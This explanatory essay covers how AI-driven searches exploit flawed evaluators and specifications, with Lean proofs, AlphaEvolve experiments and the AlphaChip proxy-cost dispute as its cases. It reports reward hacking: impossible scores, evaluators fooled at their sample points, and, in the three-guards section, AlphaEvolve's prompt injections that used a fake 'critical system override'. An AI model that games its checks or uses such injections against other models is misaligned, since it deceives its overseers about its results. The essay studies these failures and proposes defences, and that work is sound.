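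For Fermat's theorem, a Lean expert can make this comparison in a minute, because the statement uses only whole numbers and powers, which Mathlib already defines. Other statements rely on concepts that Mathlib lacks. Someone has to define these in Lean first, which often requires other new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof. A reader has to understand that code to know what the statement means.

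The classification of finite simple groups is another example. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file with the theorem statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

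Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But the theorem would still be provable if an error made it weaker, for example by adding an extra group to the list or by using a definition of "simple" that left out some groups that ought to count. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to find such errors.

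### A solution for perfect squares

An evaluator can measure the right quantity and still cover too few cases. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles, of any size, that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column of a 2025 × 2025 grid.

In a 4 × 4 grid, five tiles are enough. Each letter below is one tile, and the dots are the uncovered squares:

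```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Leaving the diagonal squares of a 4 × 4 grid uncovered would take six tiles, one more than the minimum. The difference grows with the grid, and at 2025 × 2025 the diagonal needs 4,048 tiles while the best arrangement needs 2,112. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 found a formula for the minimum from small cases, after a person told it to concentrate on grids whose side is a perfect square, n = k². The formula is k² + 2k − 3, which gives 5 for k = 2 and 2,112 for k = 45.

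Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that could tile a grid of any size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The program it evolved was unreliable at other sizes. Only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2025 are perfect squares, so even a perfect score would leave 1,980 sizes untested. This did not matter for the Olympiad question, which uses a grid of side 2025, or 45², but it would matter to someone who took the program for a general solution and used it on a grid of side 2026.

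As with cap sets, a good arrangement is only part of the answer. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad problems, gives full marks on this problem only if the solution also proves that no smaller number works.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

Most software specifications describe the output a program should give for each input. People usually want more than that, but often leave the rest unstated because a competent human programmer would take it for granted.

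A verdict often leaves out speed and cost. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard compression format, written in Lean. Language models proved several of its properties in about 20 minutes, but it runs ten times slower than the standard program. The investment firm Paradigm had AI agents write and verify part of a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that the compiled programs provably give the same outputs as the originals, but the theorem doesn't cover gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for. In the firm's tests, the compiled programs were almost three times as long as those from the usual compiler.

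Correct output can itself be a problem. DEFLATE can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a decompressor that correctly follows the format can expand a malicious one-megabyte file to a gigabyte. The project's description page, *lean-zip* by kim-em, warns of two problems, neither of which violates the round-trip theorem. The functions for processing data piece by piece have no built-in limit on output, and an attacker on the same computer could replace a folder with a link while lean-zip is unpacking an archive, so that files end up somewhere else.

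A program can be insecure even if every output is correct. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

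De Moura gives a similar example: an AI system rewrites an encryption library, and the new code takes a different path depending on the secret key. Tests would probably miss this, but requiring a proof that the running time never depends on the key would catch it. Someone has to think of requiring that proof, though, and the formal model of the program has to include timing. A proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would still succeed despite the timing leak.

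Side effects are easier to control, because a programming language can rule many of them out. In Lean, a function's type describes what it takes and returns, and must also show if the function reads files or sends data. If a sorting function's type is "list in, list out", it can't email the customer list to a stranger unless someone uses one of Lean's escape hatches to substitute other code. In lower-level languages, the specification has to rule out side effects. zkSecurity gives an example for a short program that adds two numbers on the Ethereum virtual machine. The specification lists the registers and memory locations involved, with their contents before and after, including four registers left holding intermediate results. It is much longer than "the answer is a + b", but it leaves much less freedom to whoever writes the code.

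Proofs of individual components can also leave out properties of the whole system. De Moura argues that if each component comes with a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. CC objects that proving Ethereum's addition instruction correct does nothing to prevent a flash loan attack, in which someone borrows a large sum and exploits a financial contract within a single transaction. Every instruction works correctly during such an attack. De Moura is right about any property that the component proofs together imply, but "nobody can drain this contract" is a claim about the whole system that somebody has to state and prove separately.

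### Can people review the specification instead?

A common reply is that specifications are much shorter than solutions, so people can check them even when they can't check the solutions. Kleppmann relies on this argument for software, and de Moura says writing a specification is not always easy but is easier than writing optimized code.

De Moura's best evidence comes from using a simple program as the specification for a complicated one. *Lean* (2026), his slides for a March talk, gives a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. An AI system wrote about 70 lines containing a version better suited to very deep trees and a proof that both versions always give the same result. A reader needs to understand only the three lines. This method settles the output for every input, so it can't leave a gap like the one in lean-zip's round-trip theorem. It has to leave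 speed and memory use open because the new version is meant to change them.

Amazon does something similar with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), slides for a talk in May, the Lean model of Cedar is about a tenth the size of the production code, which is written in Rust. Engineers can run the model as well as read it, and every night they compare it with the Rust code on about 100 million random inputs. These tests are weaker than a proof that the Rust code matches the model, but they help find mistakes in either one.

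The reply is much weaker when the specification is a list of properties, because a reviewer can confirm that every item is right and still not notice that one is missing. The Zstandard decompressor is a good example. Part of it builds a table with numbered rows. Each row holds a symbol, the number of bits to read next, and a starting number, which the decompressor adds to those bits to find the next row. ImperialViolet states four properties and reports that language models proved them all:

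1. The table has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for how often it occurs.
3. The next row is always one that exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of that symbol's rows leads there.

All four properties are clear, and a fast decompressor needs them, but none depends on the order of the rows. Swapping two rows with different symbols would preserve all four, yet a decompressor using the new table would turn ordinary files into nonsense. The standard fixes the order with a particular procedure and gives three sample tables. ImperialViolet's author followed the procedure and tested the code against the samples, so the real program is probably fine. If an untrusted generator had written the code and the four theorems were the only check, we would have no reason to expect the right order. Three ordinary tests against the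 samples would catch most of the errors that the theorems allow.

Sometimes there is no short specification to review. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that proving an AI-generated system completely correct would first require a flawless and comprehensive description of what it should do. Paradigm had this problem with Solidity, the main language for Ethereum programs, whose only full definition was the behaviour of its existing compiler. The firm produced a formal description, expects that it still contains errors, and has set up a contest to find them.

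Reviewing a specification once may not be enough either, because people often discover what they can prove only while trying to prove it. Paradigm's agents spent about 1,700 hours on the verified part of the compiler, at a cost of around $150,000. No person wrote or read any of the code, but people had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable as the work went on. Paradigm found that agents left to make these decisions tended to drift from the original goal or choose changes that made their own task easier.

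## Scoring functions that search learns to exploit

A sound verifier is right about the property it checks, even if that property doesn't capture everything that matters. Many evaluators are less reliable because they estimate a quantity from samples, rounded numbers or another model's answers. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep those that such an evaluator overrates. Georgiev and colleagues observed this with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

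### What makes a proxy hackable

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, credit the formal definition of reward hacking to a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises its expected score but lowers the expected true value. For a search through finished candidates, let S(x) be the score of candidate x and V(x) its true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two candidates x and y with

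S(y) > S(x) and V(y) < V(x)

Suppose one scheduling program saves 5% of a data centre's costs and scores 5, while another saves 3% and scores 8. This one pair is enough to make the score hackable, because the worse program scores higher. An evaluator that adds 10 to every correct score can't be hacked, even though all its scores are wrong, because it never reverses the order of two candidates.

Most practical proxies rank some pair in the wrong order, so we can't use the definition to predict how much harm a search will do. The harm depends on how large the errors are and how strongly the search selects for high scores.

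### Why the winner is usually overrated

Any score can be written as the true value plus an error:

S(x) = V(x) + E(x)

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3. The errors follow an independent bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Errors account for 16/25 of the scores' variance (the square of the standard deviation), so on average they account for the same share of the top scorer's lead over 50. The table gives rounded averages for the top scorer.

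| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.6 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds about eight points to the winner's score but only three to its true value.

An engineer who tested this evaluator on random candidates would probably miss the problem. Only about one candidate in 200 has an error above 10.4, so a test of 20 candidates has a 91% chance of finding none. Yet the winner among a thousand candidates typically has an error that large. An evolving search can do worse than the results in the table, because it builds new candidates from the ones that scored well, and later versions can exaggerate a design feature that causes the error.

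In this example, more searching still helps, because the errors are about as large as the real differences between candidates. Some evaluators make much larger errors. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a search system called Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The score is the sum of the radii. The best valid packings scored about 2.636, but some runs produced programs that scored more than ten billion.

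Such a score is geometrically impossible. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. The sum of any 26 numbers is at most √(26 × the sum of their squares), so the radii add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. One line of code in the evaluator can reject anything higher, but this check would still accept a false score of 2.7, which would look like a breakthrough.

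### Gaps between the test points

Some conditions, such as a function never going below zero, have to hold at infinitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues report that the loopholes AlphaEvolve exploited included evaluators that tested such conditions only at separate points.

For example, suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all of these points, although it is negative everywhere in between. Random test points would expose this function immediately, but 1,000 of them would still miss a dip below zero of width 0.0001 about 90% of the time. If such a dip raises the score, the search will favor functions that have one.

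In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve also exploited the way its evaluator estimated integrals, or areas under curves. It could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that earned an impossibly high score. For example, if an evaluator samples a curve every 0.01 units and one sample lands on a spike of height 100 and width 0.001, it counts the spike as 0.01 wide and estimates its area as 1 instead of 0.1.

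Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can calculate the area under a step function exactly by adding rectangles. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems.

An evaluator's tolerance for error can also be too loose. An account of the same project, *math discovery at scale*, describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equidistant from four others. The first verifier accepted distances that were only nearly equal. If a verifier allows differences of up to 0.001, for instance, any polygon less than 0.001 across will pass, because all its distances are close to zero.

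### A guessing game with a leaky oracle

Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that consult language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and paid 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of an oracle, a language model that had access to the function but had instructions never to reveal it.

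Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. But testing each program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. Certain wordings led it to reveal the function in its reply, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". Soon the best programs were the ones that got the oracle to do this most quickly.

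The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This is a stronger defence than an instruction to keep a secret, because a yes-or-no answer cannot contain a formula, however the question is worded. The limit did not make the answers more accurate, and the cheap model was often wrong about complicated functions. The evolved programs beat those that could not consult language models, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

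### The three guards

The second game was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

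AlphaEvolve found a strategy that always wins $110 in only a few minutes of searching. The player asks a guard, "Would you say 'yes' if I asked you whether Door A hides the $110?" The liar would lie about the door and also lies about what he would say, so the two lies cancel out. The third guard either tells the truth both times or lies both times. Every guard therefore gives the correct answer, and if it is "no", a similar question about Door B is enough to locate the money.

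Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. The perfect strategy averaged only $83, because the models could not reliably follow the nested question. AlphaEvolve tried clearer wordings, which raised the average to $93 and then $94.

The remaining gains came from manipulating the models. In its notes, AlphaEvolve proposed prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model abandon its instructions. Presenting the question as an "objective fact-check" earned $96, and asking the guard to answer as if it were the truth-teller earned $98. A false report of a system error earned $103. The program that finally averaged $110 told the guard that a "critical system override" had suspended its personality and required truthful answers.

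Whether this is cheating or good engineering depends on what the program is for. Rewriting a question so that a weak model understands it is ordinary engineering, and the versions that earned up to $94 kept the puzzle's logic. Later versions replaced that logic with a plain question and an instruction to be truthful.

If the guards really followed the rules, the original strategy would still win $110 every time. A program that asked one guard plain questions, first about Door A and then, if the answer was "no", about Door B, would win $110 from the truth-teller, but on average only $50 from the liar and $70 from the third guard, or about $77 overall. The override is a cheat as a solution to the puzzle, despite its perfect score, but it would be a success if the aim were only to get correct answers from these particular models. The score could not distinguish between these aims because it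 was the same for both.

### How one false success spreads

Training on a flawed score can build an exploit into the generator's weights. An exploit can also come to dominate a search while the weights stay fixed, because the system shows the language model its highest-scoring programs and asks for variations.

The settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used for Vesper show how an exploit could take over a search. Vesper kept up to five programs on each of five islands, and 70% of the time it chose a parent from the top fifth of an island's programs. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so one with a score of ten billion would be the parent of about 70% of new candidates, and no program that did not exploit the scoring function could displace it. After every 50 new programs, the system copied the leading ones to neighbouring islands, arranged in a ring. If copies went in both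 directions, an exploit could reach all five islands in two rounds.

FunSearch's selection rule also favors programs with falsely high scores. At a temperature of 1, if an island has two groups of programs and one scores 10 points more than the other, the higher-scoring group is chosen more than 99.99% of the time. Resetting the worst islands does not help, because an island with a falsely high score survives and can supply the program that restarts another.

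Even without exploits, these searches tend to lose variety. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that new candidates became more alike as a search went on, and that the quality of early discoveries predicted the final result. They recommend first generating many independent variations of one starting program, then beginning the evolutionary search with the best of them. An exploit cannot spread among independent variations, but if one variation finds an exploit, its score will put it in the starting population. The evaluator therefore needs to be checked before the best variations are selected.

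However, an exploit does not always ruin a search. Vesper's runs without a check for exploits produced scores above ten billion, but after the researchers removed every score above 3, the best remaining packing was as good as any found with the check. Perhaps the search kept developing valid packings because it drew 30% of parents from lower-scoring programs. The evidence is weak because each version was run only twice.

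### Exact arithmetic and cautious bounds

Computers usually store about 16 significant digits of a number. If a program adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶, the answer can be 0. Rational arithmetic, which stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers, gives the correct answer of 1. Georgiev and colleagues tried both ordinary and rational arithmetic on a problem about where a function last changes sign. Ordinary arithmetic was faster but easier for the search to exploit. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use rational numbers and extra digits.

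Approximate arithmetic can be good enough during a search if a proof follows. When AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, rounding could leave tiny overlaps. The researchers required the total overlap to be so small, around 10⁻²⁰, that they could prove an exact arrangement existed nearby.

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but doesn't help if the evaluator calculates the wrong thing. An evaluator using exact arithmetic would still accept −sin²(10πx) in the earlier example, because the function is exactly zero at the test points.

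An evaluator that checks a function only at test points can use a conservative bound to rule out negative values between them. Suppose we know that the function's slope is never steeper than 5, and we test it every 0.01 units. No point is more than 0.005 from a test point, so the function can fall at most 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 below its value at the nearest one. If it is at least 0.025 at every test point, it can't be negative anywhere in the range. However, this evaluator rejects some valid functions, and someone has to prove the limit on the slope.

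Georgiev and colleagues applied this idea to a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem. The original problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In the three-dimensional version, the corridor turns twice, once sideways and once up or down. AlphaEvolve proposed a path of small movements and rotations. The evaluator started with an object that filled the corridor, then removed every part that would leave the corridor at some point along the path.

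Standard geometry software accumulated errors over the thousands of steps, so the researchers wrote their own check. It represents the sofa as a cloud of points and counts a small cell of space towards the volume only if the whole cell provably stays inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, and the researchers' best estimate is 1.84. They estimate the two earlier designs at about 1.74 and 1.77, so the new sofa appears to be larger even at its guaranteed minimum.

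With this kind of evaluator, imprecision lowers the score, so the search cannot raise the score by finding imprecise cases. A bug in the code or a wrong description of the corridor could still inflate the result. The sofa must also be in one piece, which needs a separate check because counting cells does not establish it. For many qualities, such as whether a program is easy to maintain, nobody knows how to calculate a guaranteed lower bound.

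### Held-out tests and penalties

A held-out test evaluates the winning candidate on data the search did not use. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends this along with several simpler precautions. The evaluator should run each program twice on the same input and confirm that the outputs match. It should flag any program that finishes within microseconds, which has probably stored the answer. It should also scan the code for forbidden operations and confirm that nothing outside the editable section has changed.

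These checks work well against memorised answers and lucky random numbers, but they can't catch an exploit that works on every input. Dharna and colleagues describe one in CycleGAN, a program that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its score rewarded realistic maps and an accurate reconstruction of each photograph. The program learned to hide details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although that part of the map looked plain grey. Testing on new photographs would probably not expose this, because the program can hide their details in the same way. A better test would be to blur the map slightly before the program turns it back into a photograph.

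Held-out data also loses its value with repeated use. If engineers try a thousand candidates on the same held-out set and keep the best, that set becomes part of the search, and the winner's score will again include a large error. Google Cloud recommends a fixed random seed so that scores are repeatable, but a search can similarly adapt to that seed's sequence of random numbers, so the final test should use other seeds.

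Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to turn even hard requirements into penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because rejecting it outright gives the search no partial progress to build on. But Google's guide to reward hacking warns that AlphaEvolve may score higher by ignoring a constraint and taking the penalty. If breaking a rule adds 30 points to a score and counts as 2 units of violation, any penalty below 15 points per unit still leaves the program with a higher score.

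The two pieces of advice are compatible if the penalty only guides the search and a strict check decides which candidates can win. For packing shapes, Georgiev and colleagues used another solution. They made the overlap penalty steep enough that a small adjustment could always improve the score of an arrangement with an overlap, so an invalid arrangement could never have the best possible score. Neither method helps with a constraint that nobody thought to include.

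### A second agent as inspector

Vesper can pass each scored candidate to a second agent, which reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. This review can catch tricks that nobody has written a rule against. The system does not use rejected candidates as parents for new ones.

The inspector flagged 7.8% of the candidates from the stronger of two OpenAI models in one version of the experiment and 16.6% in another. It flagged none from the cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, but the inspector was the cheaper model, and the experiment did not measure how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. The true exploit rates may therefore differ from these percentages.

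The benefit of inspection is also uncertain. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows the best valid score unchanged in one comparison and slightly lower in the other. The cheaper model's best scores were lower with inspection in both comparisons. Inspection uses part of the budget, so the system generally tries fewer programs. A one-line rule rejecting scores above 2.88 would have removed the most extreme exploits while using almost none of the budget.

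An inspector is a learned judge, so a search can exploit it too. Rainbow Teaming's search found prompts that fooled its safety classifier, and the guards puzzle showed that a search can discover instructions that manipulate a cheap model. A comment in a program's code could manipulate an inspector in the same way. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if the inspector removes the exploits it recognises, the ones it misses survive and reproduce.

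### What human reviewers notice

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a computation to confirm a result or an expert to certify it. People are good at noticing results that make no sense, such as impossible scores or polygons shrunk almost to a point. But they cannot read every candidate in a search that produces thousands, so they usually see only the winners, and by then an exploit may have shaped the whole population of candidates.

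Developers who fix every exploit they notice may still leave others. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders at first won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

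Reviewers have the most difficulty with false scores that look believable. In CloudCast, one of the tasks Sakarvadia and colleagues used, the goal is to find a cheap way to move data between cloud computing services. The best scores averaged 0.0098 for twelve simple search methods and 0.0095 for three well-known systems. A program that scored 0.015 might be a real advance or an exploit, and there is no simple formula to rule out the score, as there is in circle packing. Someone would have to work out where the improvement came from or measure the cost of real transfers. For a chip layout or a new material, that kind of measurement can take months.

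## The dispute over AI-designed chip layouts

Google's AlphaChip is a neural network that arranges the large components of a computer chip. Its developers reported in a 2021 *Nature* paper that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Chip designers have disputed that result ever since. Measuring a layout's true quality takes too long to repeat at every step of a search, so a proxy is used instead, and much of the argument is about that proxy.

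### Placing the macros

A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Connected parts should be close together, because long wires use more power and delay signals, but tight packing can leave too little room for the wires.

Engineers judge a layout by the finished chip's power, speed and area. Measuring these requires commercial software to place all the standard cells and route the wires. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020), an early description of AlphaChip, reports that this can take from many hours to more than a day for one layout. The method learns from hundreds of thousands of layouts. Evaluating even 100,000 at ten hours each would take one machine 114 years, so the researchers needed a substitute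 measure that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds.

Circuit Training, the code that Google released in 2022, gives each layout a proxy cost, and lower is better:

R = W + γD + λC

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) explains the three terms. W is the estimated length of the wires, scaled to the size of the chip. The estimate for each connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints. If the endpoints are at (1, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. D is the average density of the fullest 10% of squares in a grid laid over the chip. C is the average of the highest 5% of wiring congestion values on the grid. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count.

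AlphaChip places one macro at a time on the grid, starting with the largest. A simple program then positions groups of standard cells by pulling connected ones together and pushing overlapping ones apart. AlphaChip receives a reward only after this step. The reward is −R, so training steers the network towards layouts with a low proxy cost. Google first trains the network on other chip blocks (pre-training) and then on the block it has to place (fine-tuning).

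The dispute mixes three questions: whether AlphaChip reaches a lower proxy cost than older methods, whether a low proxy cost leads to a good chip, and whether outsiders can reproduce the published evidence.

### The 2023 assessment and the reply

Cheng and Kahng's team at the University of California, San Diego, ran Circuit Training on three public chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. They compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search continues.

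Both methods minimised the same proxy. Annealing reached a lower value in four of the six cases and on all 17 older academic test circuits. On the two larger public designs, human experts produced better finished chips than Google's code.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, used these results and an unpublished study by other Google researchers to argue that AlphaChip had not improved on earlier methods. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he also objected that the *Nature* paper covered only five chip blocks, all confidential, and that it compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing.

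Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, replied to both critiques in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study, so his article is not an independent check on it. Their main complaint about the San Diego team is that it did not run AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper described. The table compares the set-ups, including the one from a later study by the same team.

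| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Parallel processes generating layouts to learn from | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training on each test design | Under 6 hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations, with restarts after failures |
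| Chip generation | 7 nanometres or below | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

Pre-training was the most important omission, because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. The *Nature* paper reported that on Ariane, a small open-source processor, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The San Diego team had skipped pre-training because Circuit Training's documentation described results without it as comparable or better.

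Goldie and colleagues also examined the training records for four of the six cases and concluded that all four runs had stopped too early. Their objection about chip generations is that the proxy's weights on density and congestion may need adjusting for older technologies. Below 10 nanometres, manufacturers often have to print a layer in several passes, and wiring problems appear at lower densities.

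### The updated assessment

The San Diego team responded with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time they fine-tuned the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024. They also improved their annealing program, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to replace all of them with copies of the best eight.

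The team still had smaller computing resources than those used for the *Nature* paper. It cites a follow-up paper in which Google researchers recommended the batch size the team used and found that additional layout-generating processes speed up training without improving the final result. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more graphics processors help, but its experiment stopped at eight. Nobody has ruled out a benefit from using 16, but there is little reason to expect a large one. The team also tested its set-up on the one design Google has made public, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Its proxy cost of 0.761 was better than the 0.787 from Google's published run, so the team probably did not run AlphaChip badly.

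The main comparison covered nine cases, with each of three designs tested in three technologies. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of them. Google's method won on all three versions of MemPool, the largest design. Annealing was at some disadvantage on MemPool because the team limited it to 4,500 iterations, compared with 18,000 on Ariane, to keep each run under 12 hours.

Annealing also beat AlphaChip on Google's own version of Ariane and on copies two and four times its size. On the largest copy, which has 532 macros, the scores were close, at 0.693 for annealing and 0.707 for AlphaChip (lower is better). But annealing took ten hours on a single server without graphics processors, while AlphaChip took 189 hours on eight graphics processors and five additional servers. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, running AlphaChip on another design, BlackParrot, would cost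 about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing.

The team ran AlphaChip without pre-training nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane and got an average cost of 0.949, while ten annealing runs averaged 0.926. Both sets had a standard deviation of 0.010, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The team did not repeat this test with the pre-trained version, so its narrow losses are less certain.

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, the pre-trained network's layout needed 22% less wire than that of a network trained from scratch. Pre-training also let AlphaChip handle the design with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed completely. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did worse than annealing on both designs.

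### Does a low proxy cost mean a good chip?

For most test cases, the team continued through routing and measured the finished design. The results for BlackParrot at 7 nanometres show why a better proxy score may not mean much. RePlAce is an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another. The last column is the total time by which signals arrive late across the whole design.

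| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 | 1,547 | 425 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.88 | 1,569 | 1,449 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.044 | 11.38 | 1,609 | 2,044 |
| RePlAce | 1.145 | 6.72 | 1,540 | 590 |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 | 1,536 | 357 |

Among the three layouts made by minimising the proxy, those with a lower proxy cost did better on every measure. But the human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost of the five and the best finished chip. The proxy penalised it heavily for density and congestion, yet the commercial software routed it about as cleanly as AlphaChip's.

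The choice of weights affects this ranking. The San Diego team set both weights to 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers, but the *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for each. With weights of 0.01, the human layout would score 0.080 and the pre-trained AlphaChip's 0.084, where lower is better. AlphaChip might have found a different layout if it had trained with those weights. Even so, the proxy is weak evidence of superhuman design if adjusting two weights can reverse its ranking of human and machine layouts.

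Cheng and colleagues had already tested the proxy more directly in 2023. They took 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs, finished each design, and compared the layouts in pairs. The measure they used, Kendall's rank correlation, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

A correlation of 1 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost is always better in the finished chip, and 0 means that it is better no more often than chance. Fifteen layouts make 105 pairs. The layout with the lower proxy cost had less wire in about 66 of them, for a correlation of 0.257, and used less power in about 55, for a correlation of 0.048.

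Goldie and colleagues replied that most of the correlations were at least positive, and that many successful machine-learning systems train on targets only loosely related to what people want. They also objected that the study used one old technology and excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. With only fifteen layouts, a correlation of 0.19 in either direction could easily arise by chance even if the proxy had no relationship to the finished chip.

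The updated study repeated the test with 30 layouts at 7 nanometres:

| Measure of the finished chip | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.090 | 55% |
| Worst single delay | 0.051 | 53% |

The proxy is more useful for predicting wire length and power than the 2023 results suggested, but for timing it did barely better than chance. Markov had predicted this because the formula doesn't calculate signal delays. The San Diego team found that AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in six of the nine main cases, although neither method was optimizing for it.

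The objection about excluding poor layouts still applies, because the new test used one design and only layouts with a cost below 1.0. Correlations are usually weaker within a narrow range, so the proxy's correlation may be stronger across all possible layouts. But a search ends by choosing among good layouts, where the proxy's errors matter most, as with any proxy under strong selection.

Judged by chip quality, both sides' favoured algorithms may look worst next to ordinary commercial software. A placement tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and never needed more than two hours.

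### What outsiders can reproduce

The original results depend on confidential blocks from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's chips for running AI, so nobody outside Google can repeat those experiments exactly. Goldie and colleagues say that the method is fully open source and that a separate Google team replicated the results before releasing the code. However, Google supplies the proxy calculation and the program that positions the standard cells only in compiled form. In November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone outside the company.

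The critics' evidence was not fully open at first either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 45-nanometre results and did not receive them, and the 12-nanometre technology is confidential. For the updated study, the critics published their scripts, data and 7-nanometre test cases, and other researchers have since replicated the annealing results.

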